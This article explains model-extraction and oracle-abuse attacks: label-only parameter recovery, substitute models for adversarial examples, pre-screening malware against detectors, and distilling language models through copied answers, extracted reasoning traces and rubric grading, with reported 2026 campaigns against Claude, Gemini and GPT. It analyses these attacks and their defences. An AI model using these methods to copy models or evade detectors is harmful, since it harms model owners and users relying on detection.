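In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) pointed out that the method struggles with neurons that are on for nearly every input and so hardly ever cause a bend. A single such neuron can stop the attack or leave a lasting error in the copy, and finding an input that switches it off takes exponentially longer in deeper networks. They concluded that the attack does not always run in polynomial time, and proposed inferring such a neuron's weights from its effect on later layers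 instead.

Finding the sign was another weak point. Carlini and colleagues determined it by moving along the boundary in both directions to see which one disturbed the later layers sooner, but in their experiments on trained networks they simulated this step with full access to the network's internals. They have since carried out the whole attack using only labels, but on an untrained network whose weights they chose to make the sign much easier to find.

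The first complete label-only recovery of trained deep networks came in September 2026, in Ito, Miura and Todo's *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They found that they could recover a neuron's sign by comparing directions they had already recorded, without further queries. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, where they supplied the other information, their basic method got 506 of 510 signs right from 50 bends per neuron, while the older method got 337 right from the same bends. They then ran the full attack on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, which they had trained on small greyscale images of digits or clothing. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never on, and the copies matched the originals' labels 98.5% to 100% of the time.

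Those percentages may not hold for real images, because Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise, not on pictures of digits or clothing. They also used noise to decide which neurons were almost never on, and some of those neurons might turn on for a photograph. However, the weights they did recover were correct to about five decimal places. Even complete agreement between two separately trained models would not guarantee such closely matching weights.

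The number of queries is the larger obstacle. The four-layer networks have about 13,500 parameters each and took more than 5 billion queries. The six-layer networks, which are barely bigger, took over 100 billion. Tramèr and colleagues measured about a tenth of a second per query on Amazon's service. At that rate, 5 billion queries sent one at a time would take almost 16 years. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to submit any numbers as input, and the network must be fully connected and calculate with high precision. Most commercial image classifiers would fail at least one of these conditions.

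Other researchers are trying to remove some of these conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who do not know the network's design in advance, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines parameter recovery with training on the target's answers. For now, direct recovery works only on networks that are tiny by commercial standards, so anyone who wants a copy of a large classifier still has to train one.

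### Fooling the target with a rough copy

Even a poor copy of a classifier can help an attacker make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them but a person would still recognize them. The standard ways of making these require the model's gradients, which an outsider cannot compute from labels. Papernot and colleagues instead trained a substitute model and used its gradients to make examples that they hoped the target would also misclassify.

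The main target in "Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers had trained it through MetaMind, an online service that handled the training automatically, did not disclose the network's design, and returned only labels. The network was right about 95% of the time.

They began with 150 images of digits that the network had not seen in training. After obtaining labels for these and training a first substitute, they used it to make new images. For each image x, they computed how the substitute's score for the label that the target had given would respond to a small change in each pixel. They then moved every pixel by a fixed step λ according to the sign of that response:

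new image = x + λ · sgn(J(x)),

where J(x) stands for the list of responses and λ was 0.1 on a scale on which black and white are one unit apart. Such steps go in the directions in which the substitute's output is changing, where more labels are most likely to improve it. The new images doubled the collection, the target labelled them, and the loop started again. Over six rounds, the substitute's accuracy rose from 25% to 81%.

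To make the adversarial examples, the attackers shifted every pixel in 10,000 test digits by an amount ε of 0.3, in whichever direction most increased the substitute model's error. They submitted the altered digits to MetaMind, whose network misclassified 84.24% of them.

They repeated the attack with a starting set of 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, in case the first set had been too similar to the training data. They then attacked digit classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services, using logistic regressions as substitute models.

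| Target | Substitute's training | Altered digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | six rounds, starting from 150 test images | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | six rounds, starting from 100 hand-drawn digits (6,400 images in the end) | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 800 queries | 96.19% |
| Google | 800 queries | 88.94% |

Researchers call this carry-over between models transferability. One plausible reason is that the two models learned to separate the same classes and have similar boundaries, so a change that pushes a digit across one boundary tends to push it across the other. Papernot and colleagues found some support for this in the correlation between the gradients of substitutes and targets.

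Transferability does not depend much on the substitute's accuracy. In a separate experiment with 43 kinds of traffic sign, adversarial examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from substitutes with 71% accuracy, or better than them. *D-ADD* (2025) likewise notes that copies built for evasion classify much less accurately than copies built for use. The rival could not sell a skin-lesion classifier that was right 60% of the time, but it might be enough for someone trying to get a particular image past the clinic's model.

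The Amazon result was probably the easiest to get, although it looks the most impressive. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, the same type as the substitute, and such simple models are known to be especially easy to fool. A shift of 0.3 is also nearly a third of the full range from black to white, so people can still read the digits but would notice the change. The attackers had also trained these 2016 models themselves, on a simple task. The lasting contribution is the demonstration that the attack can work using only labels, with no inside knowledge and hardly any data.

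Later attacks rely less on the target's labels. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogate models to attack Google's commercial image-labelling service. The attack changed the service's top label for 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries per image, far too few to train a model. It relied mainly on the surrogates to design each alteration and used the queries to correct it. The alterations were also much smaller, changing pixel values by at most 12 on a scale of 255. However, the test was lenient, because any change to the top label counted as a success, and Google's service has so many labels that the new one might have been nearly as apt as the old.

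### Evasion and screening without a copy

An attacker can also search for an evading input by querying the target directly. The search generally starts with one input that the target rejects and another that it accepts. The attacker repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point just on the accepted side of the boundary, then moves along the boundary towards the rejected input, checking the label after each step. The result is an input that is very close to the rejected one but that the target accepts. This method suits images best, because any mixture of two pictures is another picture. Two emails or two programs have no obvious halfway point, so the attacker has to make separate changes, such as replacing a word, and check how the target labels the result.

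Tramèr and colleagues note that both theory and experiment suggest that finding one such input (evasion) is easier than copying the model (extraction). This makes sense, since the evader needs only one input that the model gets wrong, while the copier has to reproduce the whole decision boundary. However, the owner can see every attempt the attacker makes by querying the model directly, but not attempts made on a copy.

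The simplest way to use a classifier's labels, and perhaps the most practical, is to submit several versions of an input and keep those that pass. A malware author can do this with a detector, just as a spammer can reword a message to get it past a filter. Neither has to train a model, compute a gradient or understand how the classifier works. The malware author is looking for the detector's mistakes, but its correct verdicts are just as useful because they identify the versions to discard.

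Suppose a malware author prepares 100 variants of a file, and a detector would catch 95 of them. If the author submits them all to the detector first and releases only the five it misses, the detector protects its users against none of the released files. The vendor measured its 95% detection rate on files whose authors had not checked them beforehand, so the rate doesn't show how well the detector protects users against this author.

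## How are language models used as labellers?

A language model's label is text, so one query can yield much more than a finding such as "melanoma". The text may be an answer, a chain of reasoning or a grade for another model's work, and an attacker can train a second model on any of these. Developers call this technique distillation. The teacher model produces the training data, and the student model learns from it. AI companies routinely distil their own models. During 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies published accounts of outsiders distilling models without permission, and most of these accounts blame Chinese companies.

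### From a class to a text

Suppose the clinic now sells a language model that reads a dermatologist's description of a lesion and writes an assessment. This model is still a classifier. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the text. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each step assigns one of 100,000 classes, and a 300-token assessment is a sequence of 300 labels.

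A two-class label carries at most one bit of information, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, and a 300-token answer up to about 5,000. The actual amount is much smaller because most words are fairly predictable from the words before them. Still, a paragraph about a skin lesion can mention its ragged border, explain why a harmless mole is unlikely and recommend a biopsy, whereas the label "melanoma" gives only the diagnosis.

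A chatbot's customer gets less information about each prediction than the classifier's customers did, and usually sees only the words that the model picked. This is label-only access, repeated for each of the few hundred tokens in an answer. A company that distils its own model can also give the student the teacher's probabilities for every token, which show what other words would have been nearly as good.

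### Answers as training examples

The rival company can write 50,000 case descriptions, send them to the clinic's model and store the assessments. It then trains its student by supervised fine-tuning, which means adjusting an already trained model on examples of good answers. For each example, the training program measures how improbable the student finds the teacher's answer:

loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

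Here x is the question, yₜ is the answer's t-th token, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the earlier tokens. If the teacher wrote "biopsy" where the student gave that word a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.30 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.69. The loss doesn't measure whether a biopsy was the right advice, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes and verbal habits along with its knowledge.

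A few thousand answers can be worth collecting. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a smaller OpenAI model to help translate and rework them into 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these examples. A set this small can be useful because the student model has already learned language and many facts from its general training, much as the knockoff image classifiers started from a network already trained on images.

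The attacker's questions determine what the student learns, and the attacker does not always want the student to resemble the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests for "censorship-safe" ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic attributes these requests to the Chinese company DeepSeek and thinks DeepSeek probably meant to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

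A student also doesn't automatically learn the teacher's safeguards. If the attacker asks only questions that the teacher will answer, the training set contains no refusals to learn from. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* raises this problem for cybersecurity, where harmless coding answers may teach skills that are also useful for attacks. The student could then help with an attack that the teacher would have refused.

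### Reasoning traces as richer examples

Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. Before recommending a biopsy, the clinic's model might generate text that describes a lesion as asymmetrical, gives an old scar as a possible explanation, and rules that out because the lesion has grown since spring. A student trained on the trace as well as the recommendation can learn these steps directly, instead of having to infer how the description leads to the conclusion.

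The training method is the same supervised fine-tuning, with the trace placed before the answer. The student learns to write out similar steps before it answers new cases.

Developers have an obvious reason to withhold these traces. Gemini users typically get a summary instead, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). OpenAI calls full traces "protected reasoning". An attacker can still ask a model to explain a finished answer step by step, and Anthropic reports that DeepSeek collected such explanations in bulk. Because the model writes these explanations afterwards, they may not match the steps that led to the answer.

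Under the working definition of oracle abuse, an explanation that a model gives on request is a valid output, because explaining answers is part of its ordinary job. A trace that the developer has chosen to withhold is not a valid output, and extracting it is more like the attack on the joke-rating service's hidden prompt than like the rival's labelling. An attacker may still want both for the same purpose, and the student model learns from both in the same way.

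### Grades as rewards

An attacker can also have the student write the answers and the target model mark them. The student then learns by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, or reward:

1. The student writes several answers to the same question.
2. The attacker sends each answer to the target with a rubric, which is a list of marking criteria, and gets back a score.
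3. Training makes the answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less so.
4. The changed student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If four assessments of the same lesion score 3, 5, 8 and 4 out of 10, the average is 5. Training pushes the student strongly towards the third assessment, which is 3 points above average, and away from the first, which is 2 points below. It pushes the student slightly away from the fourth and neither towards nor away from the second, which equals the average.

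Some attackers may prefer to ask which of two answers is better, since comparisons are often easier to make consistently than scores. They can use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that the target prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the same conversion that the clinic's small logistic regression used, applied here to the difference between two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. After training, the reward model can score as many answers as the attacker likes without querying the target again.

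When the target is used to grade answers, the label is small again, often a single number or letter. This is a very pure form of oracle abuse, because the attacker supplies everything except the judgement. The student never imitates the target's prose, so it will probably sound less like the target than a student trained on copied answers, and its origins may be harder to recognize. But it can pick up the target's weaknesses as a grader. For example, if the target tends to give long answers higher marks, the student will learn to pad its answers.

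Anthropic reports one case in which DeepSeek's requests included rubric-based grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Grading was one of three aims in a campaign of over 150,000 exchanges, and Anthropic does not say how many were for grading or how the grades affected DeepSeek's models. Used directly as rewards, 150,000 grades would cover less than two passes over a set of 10,000 questions with eight answers each, since each pass needs 80,000. If the grades were instead used to train a reward model, that model could score further answers without more requests to Claude.

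Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of problems for the student to attempt. According to Anthropic, the campaigns it found were also meant to produce tens of thousands of these. The target wrote the problems, and something else, perhaps an automatic test of whether a program runs, could mark the student's answers.

### How much do exact traces add?

In a study published on November 20, 2026, OpenAI tested what a student model gains from seeing a teacher model's exact reasoning. The teacher worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and the researchers trained two students on the results. Both students started as the same pretrained model, so differences in their scores should come from the training data. One had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The other, the baseline, learned from what a customer normally sees: final responses, summaries of the reasoning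 and the teacher's interactions with software tools.

After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the baseline student. The researchers then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that, after this training, the exact-trace student led only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the baseline student did better with less computing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this meant computing used at inference, while the model is answering.

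OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces can limit how much cyberattack capability passes to a student. The results support this conclusion for a student that gets no further training, and for one that can spend heavily on each answer, which someone planning a serious attack might well pay for. For a cheaper model after reinforcement learning, the results are evidence against it. The comparison measures only the extra value of the traces, so it doesn't show how much both students learned from the material that any customer can see.

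Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more sceptical about hiding traces. They point out that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, whereas a real attacker would probably then use reinforcement learning. When they added that stage, simple attacks using data easily obtained from current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defence will probably fail if it reveals enough for an attacker to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

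The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both, reinforcement learning made the exact traces less important. This is probably because fine-tuning mainly starts the student reasoning in a useful way, and the rewards then favour steps that lead to correct answers and correct many of the flaws in an approximate trace. OpenAI's result at the highest computing budget suggests that exact traces may still have some advantage, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI has strengthened its protections and reports that the success rate of one kind of extraction attack fell from 54% to 0.2%.

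### The same technique with permission

Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", and AI companies regularly use it to turn their large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Google sells distillation as a cloud service but prohibits customers from distilling Gemini without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. It mentions adapting a model to a specialized field, such as the life sciences, as a legitimate use.

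An authorized student model and an unauthorized one could learn from the same questions and answers, with the same loss function. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* therefore counts distillation as adversarial only if it is systematic and the teacher's owner has not authorized it.

A provider's terms of service usually set out whether its model may be used as a labeller. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has similar rules. Breaking such terms is not necessarily a crime. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, another account of the Reuters investigation, states that distillation is not illegal and is common in many countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July 2026, but for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses into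 theft of intellectual property.

Not everyone in the industry thinks owners should be able to forbid the practice. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development and argued that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage (The Indian Express, *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*).

### The campaigns reported in 2026

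On February 12, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English across many tasks. It says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the internal reasoning traces. Google did not name the attackers, but it attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It said it had seen no direct attacks on its frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

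On February 23, Anthropic reported much larger numbers and named three companies. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating its terms and its ban on commercial access from China.

| Company blamed | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
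| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1%. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which suggests that the operators wanted the most capable teacher model they could get.

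In April, White House official Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names the three companies from Anthropic's February report, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, according to The Indian Express. The agencies write that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also think the Chinese government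 likely knew.

The advisory gives more detail than the companies' reports on which skills each firm wanted. It lists legal work and creative writing for DeepSeek, mathematics and software engineering for Moonshot, and customer-service dialogue for Alibaba. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that, according to the agencies, Z.AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' chain-of-thought reasoning.

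The agencies' account of DeepSeek seems to get either the period or the list of models wrong. They write that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 only at the end of September 2025, and R1 had come out that January. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch. The models that Moonshot supposedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so training on its answers may not have been abuse.

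On September 30, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract protected reasoning. The activity started at a low volume in early July. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted an extraction pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI's investigators then found related activity in a cluster of over 15,000 users and stopped it by July 28.

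The 16,000 requests OpenAI reported are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 16 million exchanges, because OpenAI's figure covers one suspicious pattern over two days and Anthropic's covers all the traffic in three campaigns. OpenAI's figure also counts attempts, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not say how many had succeeded, which models the operators had targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

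### Counts and attributions

The counts of requests and accounts are the most reliable numbers in the reports because a company can take them from its own logs, but they still depend on its judgement of which requests belong to a campaign. Anthropic acknowledges that a single prompt may look harmless, and says that the signs of distillation are huge volume, repetitive structure and a concentration on a few valuable skills. A business that tests its own product by sending thousands of similar coding questions might show some of the same signs. The logs also don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the server, so the owner normally has to infer that somebody trained a model on it.

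Naming the company responsible takes a further inference. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions. Its evidence includes network addresses and request metadata, which it says led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also checked the timing of the MiniMax campaign against that company's public product plans. The case is fairly detailed, but Anthropic's post describes the records without reproducing them, so outsiders can't check its interpretation.

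OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this attribution.

Researchers outside the accusing companies, from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and other organizations, gave open models the first few words of reasoning traces from closed models and compared what followed. For certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and one from the US company Thinking Machines did not show this similarity to Claude, so not all open models write this way. The researchers cautioned that their work "cannot causally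 establish distillation". Kimi K3 might, for instance, have learned some of these phrases from American models' output that other people had posted online.

The Reuters investigation avoids the problem of attribution for the cases it covers, because it relies on what Chinese organizations have written about themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents describe researchers using American models to produce answers, code and solutions to hard problems, and companies building software to automate the work. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material in several languages. The documents are good evidence that the practice is widespread in China, but they don't confirm the covert campaigns, because openly reporting the use of a few thousand answers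 is different from secretly collecting millions.

None of these sources shows how much the student models improved. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill and the company doing the training.

### Replies and counter-charges

In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation. Tom's Hardware reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too soon to know whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before the agencies' advisory and OpenAI's disclosure, so it does not address the more specific claims in either.

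Chinese officials have defended the technique more than the companies have. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told US Commerce Department officials that distillation was a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official who spoke to Reuters, and China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters's questions. People in the Chinese industry also told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had contributed to their progress. That could be true even if they used distillation extensively, but it conflicts with the agencies' view that distillation is the core of that progress.

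Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's complaint about intellectual property theft "a somewhat loaded position". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on enormous amounts of text without the authors' permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

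Training on books and web pages without permission is comparable to oracle abuse as far as consent is concerned. It is not oracle abuse, because no deployed model labels anything, and API customers have accepted terms that forbid training a competitor. But an author whose novel was used to train Claude without permission may reasonably see little moral difference, and the companies' argument that unauthorized training is theft is less persuasive because they have not applied it to their own training.

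## Does the attacker save anything?

Copying a classifier often saves the attacker very little. If the attacker already has the right kind of inputs, the target provides only labels, which the attacker may be able to buy elsewhere for a few cents each. Without those inputs, the attacker needs far more queries. Copying saves more where labels are expensive, as in medicine or the long worked answers that language models produce. The broadest published estimate for language models is that training on a stronger model's answers cuts the computing needed to nearly match that model several-fold, though probably less than tenfold.

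### The cost inequality

Shafran, Shumailov, Erdogdu and Papernot make the sceptical case in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. Papers on model extraction usually assume that the attacker saves money, but Shafran and colleagues knew of none that formally defined success. Their own test compares two bills. The owner pays to collect examples and have them labelled, and the attacker comes out ahead only if

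n × (p + c) > nₐ × (pₐ + cₐ).

Here n is the number of examples the owner needs, p is the price of a label and c is the cost of collecting one example. The attacker's figures have the subscript a, so pₐ is the price of a query. The formula omits the cost of training, which both sides pay.

One worked example is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Collecting the pictures costs practically nothing, because anyone can find such photographs online. Amazon's labelling service charged 4 cents an image, so labelling the whole set would cost $2,400.

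An attacker with no suitable photographs can try data-free extraction, which uses invented queries. In Truong and colleagues' 2021 version, a generator network produces images on which the copy's and the target's outputs differ, and the copy then learns to match the target on them. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's output would change if an image changed slightly, and can only estimate this by sending more queries. The attack works well on CIFAR-10, but it takes about 20 million queries. To stay under $2,400, the attacker must pay less than $0.00012 per query.

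Shafran and colleagues are nearly right to conclude that the attack stops being worthwhile once the owner charges even a minimal price. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction in 2019. At that price, 20 million queries would cost $2,000, leaving $400 for the computing needed by the generator.

An attacker with 3,000 real images, 5% of the target's training set, breaks even at $0.80 a query. That figure is too generous to the attacker, because copies trained on 10% of the set were right only 79.21% of the time, against 95.54% for the target, and a copy trained on 5% would hardly match it. On easier tasks, such as reading house numbers, 5% was enough. Copies trained on half the set reached 92.09%, but that takes 30,000 queries, which lowers the break-even price to $0.08 a query.

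The attacker could also send the same 3,000 images to Amazon's labellers for $120, or 4 cents each. Someone who already has the photographs therefore saves money only if a query costs less than 4 cents, not 80 cents.

### Labels and little else

That comparison is fair only if the target's labels are no more useful for training a copy than labels from another source. To check, Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the same images using the target's full confidence scores, its top label alone, or the true labels from the data set. The copies were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed, so querying the target did not save computing time either.

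Confidence scores did help attackers who had few relevant images. One attacker had 1% of the training data and filled the rest of its query budget with random images. Getting scores instead of only labels raised its copy's accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. For an attacker with 10% of the data, the same change raised accuracy by only 1.25 points.

*Knockoff Nets* showed that attackers can also learn from images unrelated to the task. This works only if the target treats unfamiliar inputs much as it treats familiar ones. Suppose the boundary between two classes is a straight line through a known point. Two queries anywhere along the line reveal its slope, even in a region where no real inputs fall. If the owner bends the line outside the region where real inputs fall, an attacker who doesn't know where that region is needs at least six queries. With more bends, the attacker needs ten.

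Shafran and colleagues built a target that does this to real attacks. It works as follows:

1. The original classifier processes the input and computes its confidence scores, which the researchers have softened so that it is less sure of everything.
2. If the highest score is above a threshold, the user gets the real answer.
3. If not, a second module finds the nearest of 50 reference points, five for each class.
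4. The module swaps that point's class for another and returns plausible scores for the wrong class.

Similar inputs tend to get the same wrong answer, so the false boundaries are about as smooth as the real ones and the attacker cannot easily spot them.

With the ordinary target, adding images from other sources improved an attacker's results by up to 50% if it had 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% if it had half. Modifying the target removed most of this benefit. Accuracy fell towards what the attacker could have achieved with its real images alone, and sometimes below it. The copies also matched the false answers more often than the 10% expected by chance, so they had used part of their capacity to learn those answers. The modification worked less well on a language task, where even a meaningless string of real words resembled the target's training data.

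The modification also lowers the target's accuracy on genuine test images, from 95.5% to 84.1% with a threshold of 90% and to 60.4% with a threshold of 95%. Shafran and colleagues present the modified target as an experiment, not a defence. The experiment shows that unrelated images are useful only because of how targets happen to treat them. But ordinary classifiers do treat them that way, so an attacker with few relevant images can still save on collecting data.

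### When labels are the expensive part

The clinic's rival has 50,000 photographs but no findings, so it needs labels, even though getting only labels would disappoint someone who hoped to steal a model cheaply. If a dermatologist charged $2 to examine each photograph, labelling them all would cost $100,000. The clinic's classifier would do it for $2,500, at 5 cents a query. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data is an exception to their argument. The saving is smaller if the classifier is often wrong, because the rival must then either pay doctors to find the mistakes or train on them.

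Language models can do expert work for even less. In *D-Skill* (2026), a small OpenAI model completed spreadsheet tasks for 0.35 cents each. Its teacher cost 8.3 times as much, or about 3 cents a task. Amazon's human labellers charged more than that to say whether a picture showed a cat. An accountant who earned $60 an hour and spent ten minutes on a spreadsheet task would cost $10.

The attacker may save even more by using a model for grading, because reinforcement learning needs new grades every time the student model writes new answers. At a dollar a grade, human markers would charge $80,000 for a single pass over 10,000 questions with eight answers each, and training would have to wait for them.

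The cost inequality also doesn't fit attackers who want the target's mistakes. A malware author already knows that the file is malicious, so only the detector's verdict is useful. An attacker who wants fidelity needs to reproduce the target's errors, which training on true labels won't reliably do. Shafran and colleagues leave fidelity attacks out of their study on the grounds that the exact methods need far more queries. But a rough copy can be enough for evasion, as it was against MetaMind's digit classifier.

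### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Computing is the main expense of building a large language model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training a model like GPT-4o would take over 27 million hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $55 million. An outsider who could get the same abilities by collecting the model's answers would avoid nearly all of this cost.

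In 2023 many people thought outsiders could copy ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. The resulting models seemed almost as good as ChatGPT, and their developers often described them that way. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. For broad imitation, they gathered roughly 90,000 examples of ChatGPT's output that other people had already published, so this dataset required no paid queries.

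The imitation models mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, for example, the model did so 13% of the time before training, and the most heavily trained version did so 81% of the time. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, paid raters judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than before training, and more imitation data didn't help.

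Targeted imitation worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a general knowledge test on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Starting model | Before training | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

These scores may exaggerate both effects. The test counts only answers that match the expected wording, so a model's score can fall because it has learned to reply in chatty paragraphs, or rise because it has practised short answers, even if its knowledge hasn't changed.

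Gudibande and colleagues concluded that starting from a better base model helps much more than adding imitation data. Shafran and colleagues found a similar pattern for classifiers, where the attacker's own images mattered more than its choice of queries. In both cases, the outcome depended mostly on what the imitator already had.

### Students that learn from worked reasoning

The 2023 experiments used ordinary chat answers and base models that were weak by later standards. In January 2025, DeepSeek released student models trained on about 800,000 examples curated with its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so this was not abuse, but it shows what the technique can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the students' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

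| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these students outperformed the small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. More recent students are stronger. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 88.5 on AIME 2024 and 83.3 on AIME 2025. The broad 2023 claim that imitation improves style but not problem solving no longer holds.

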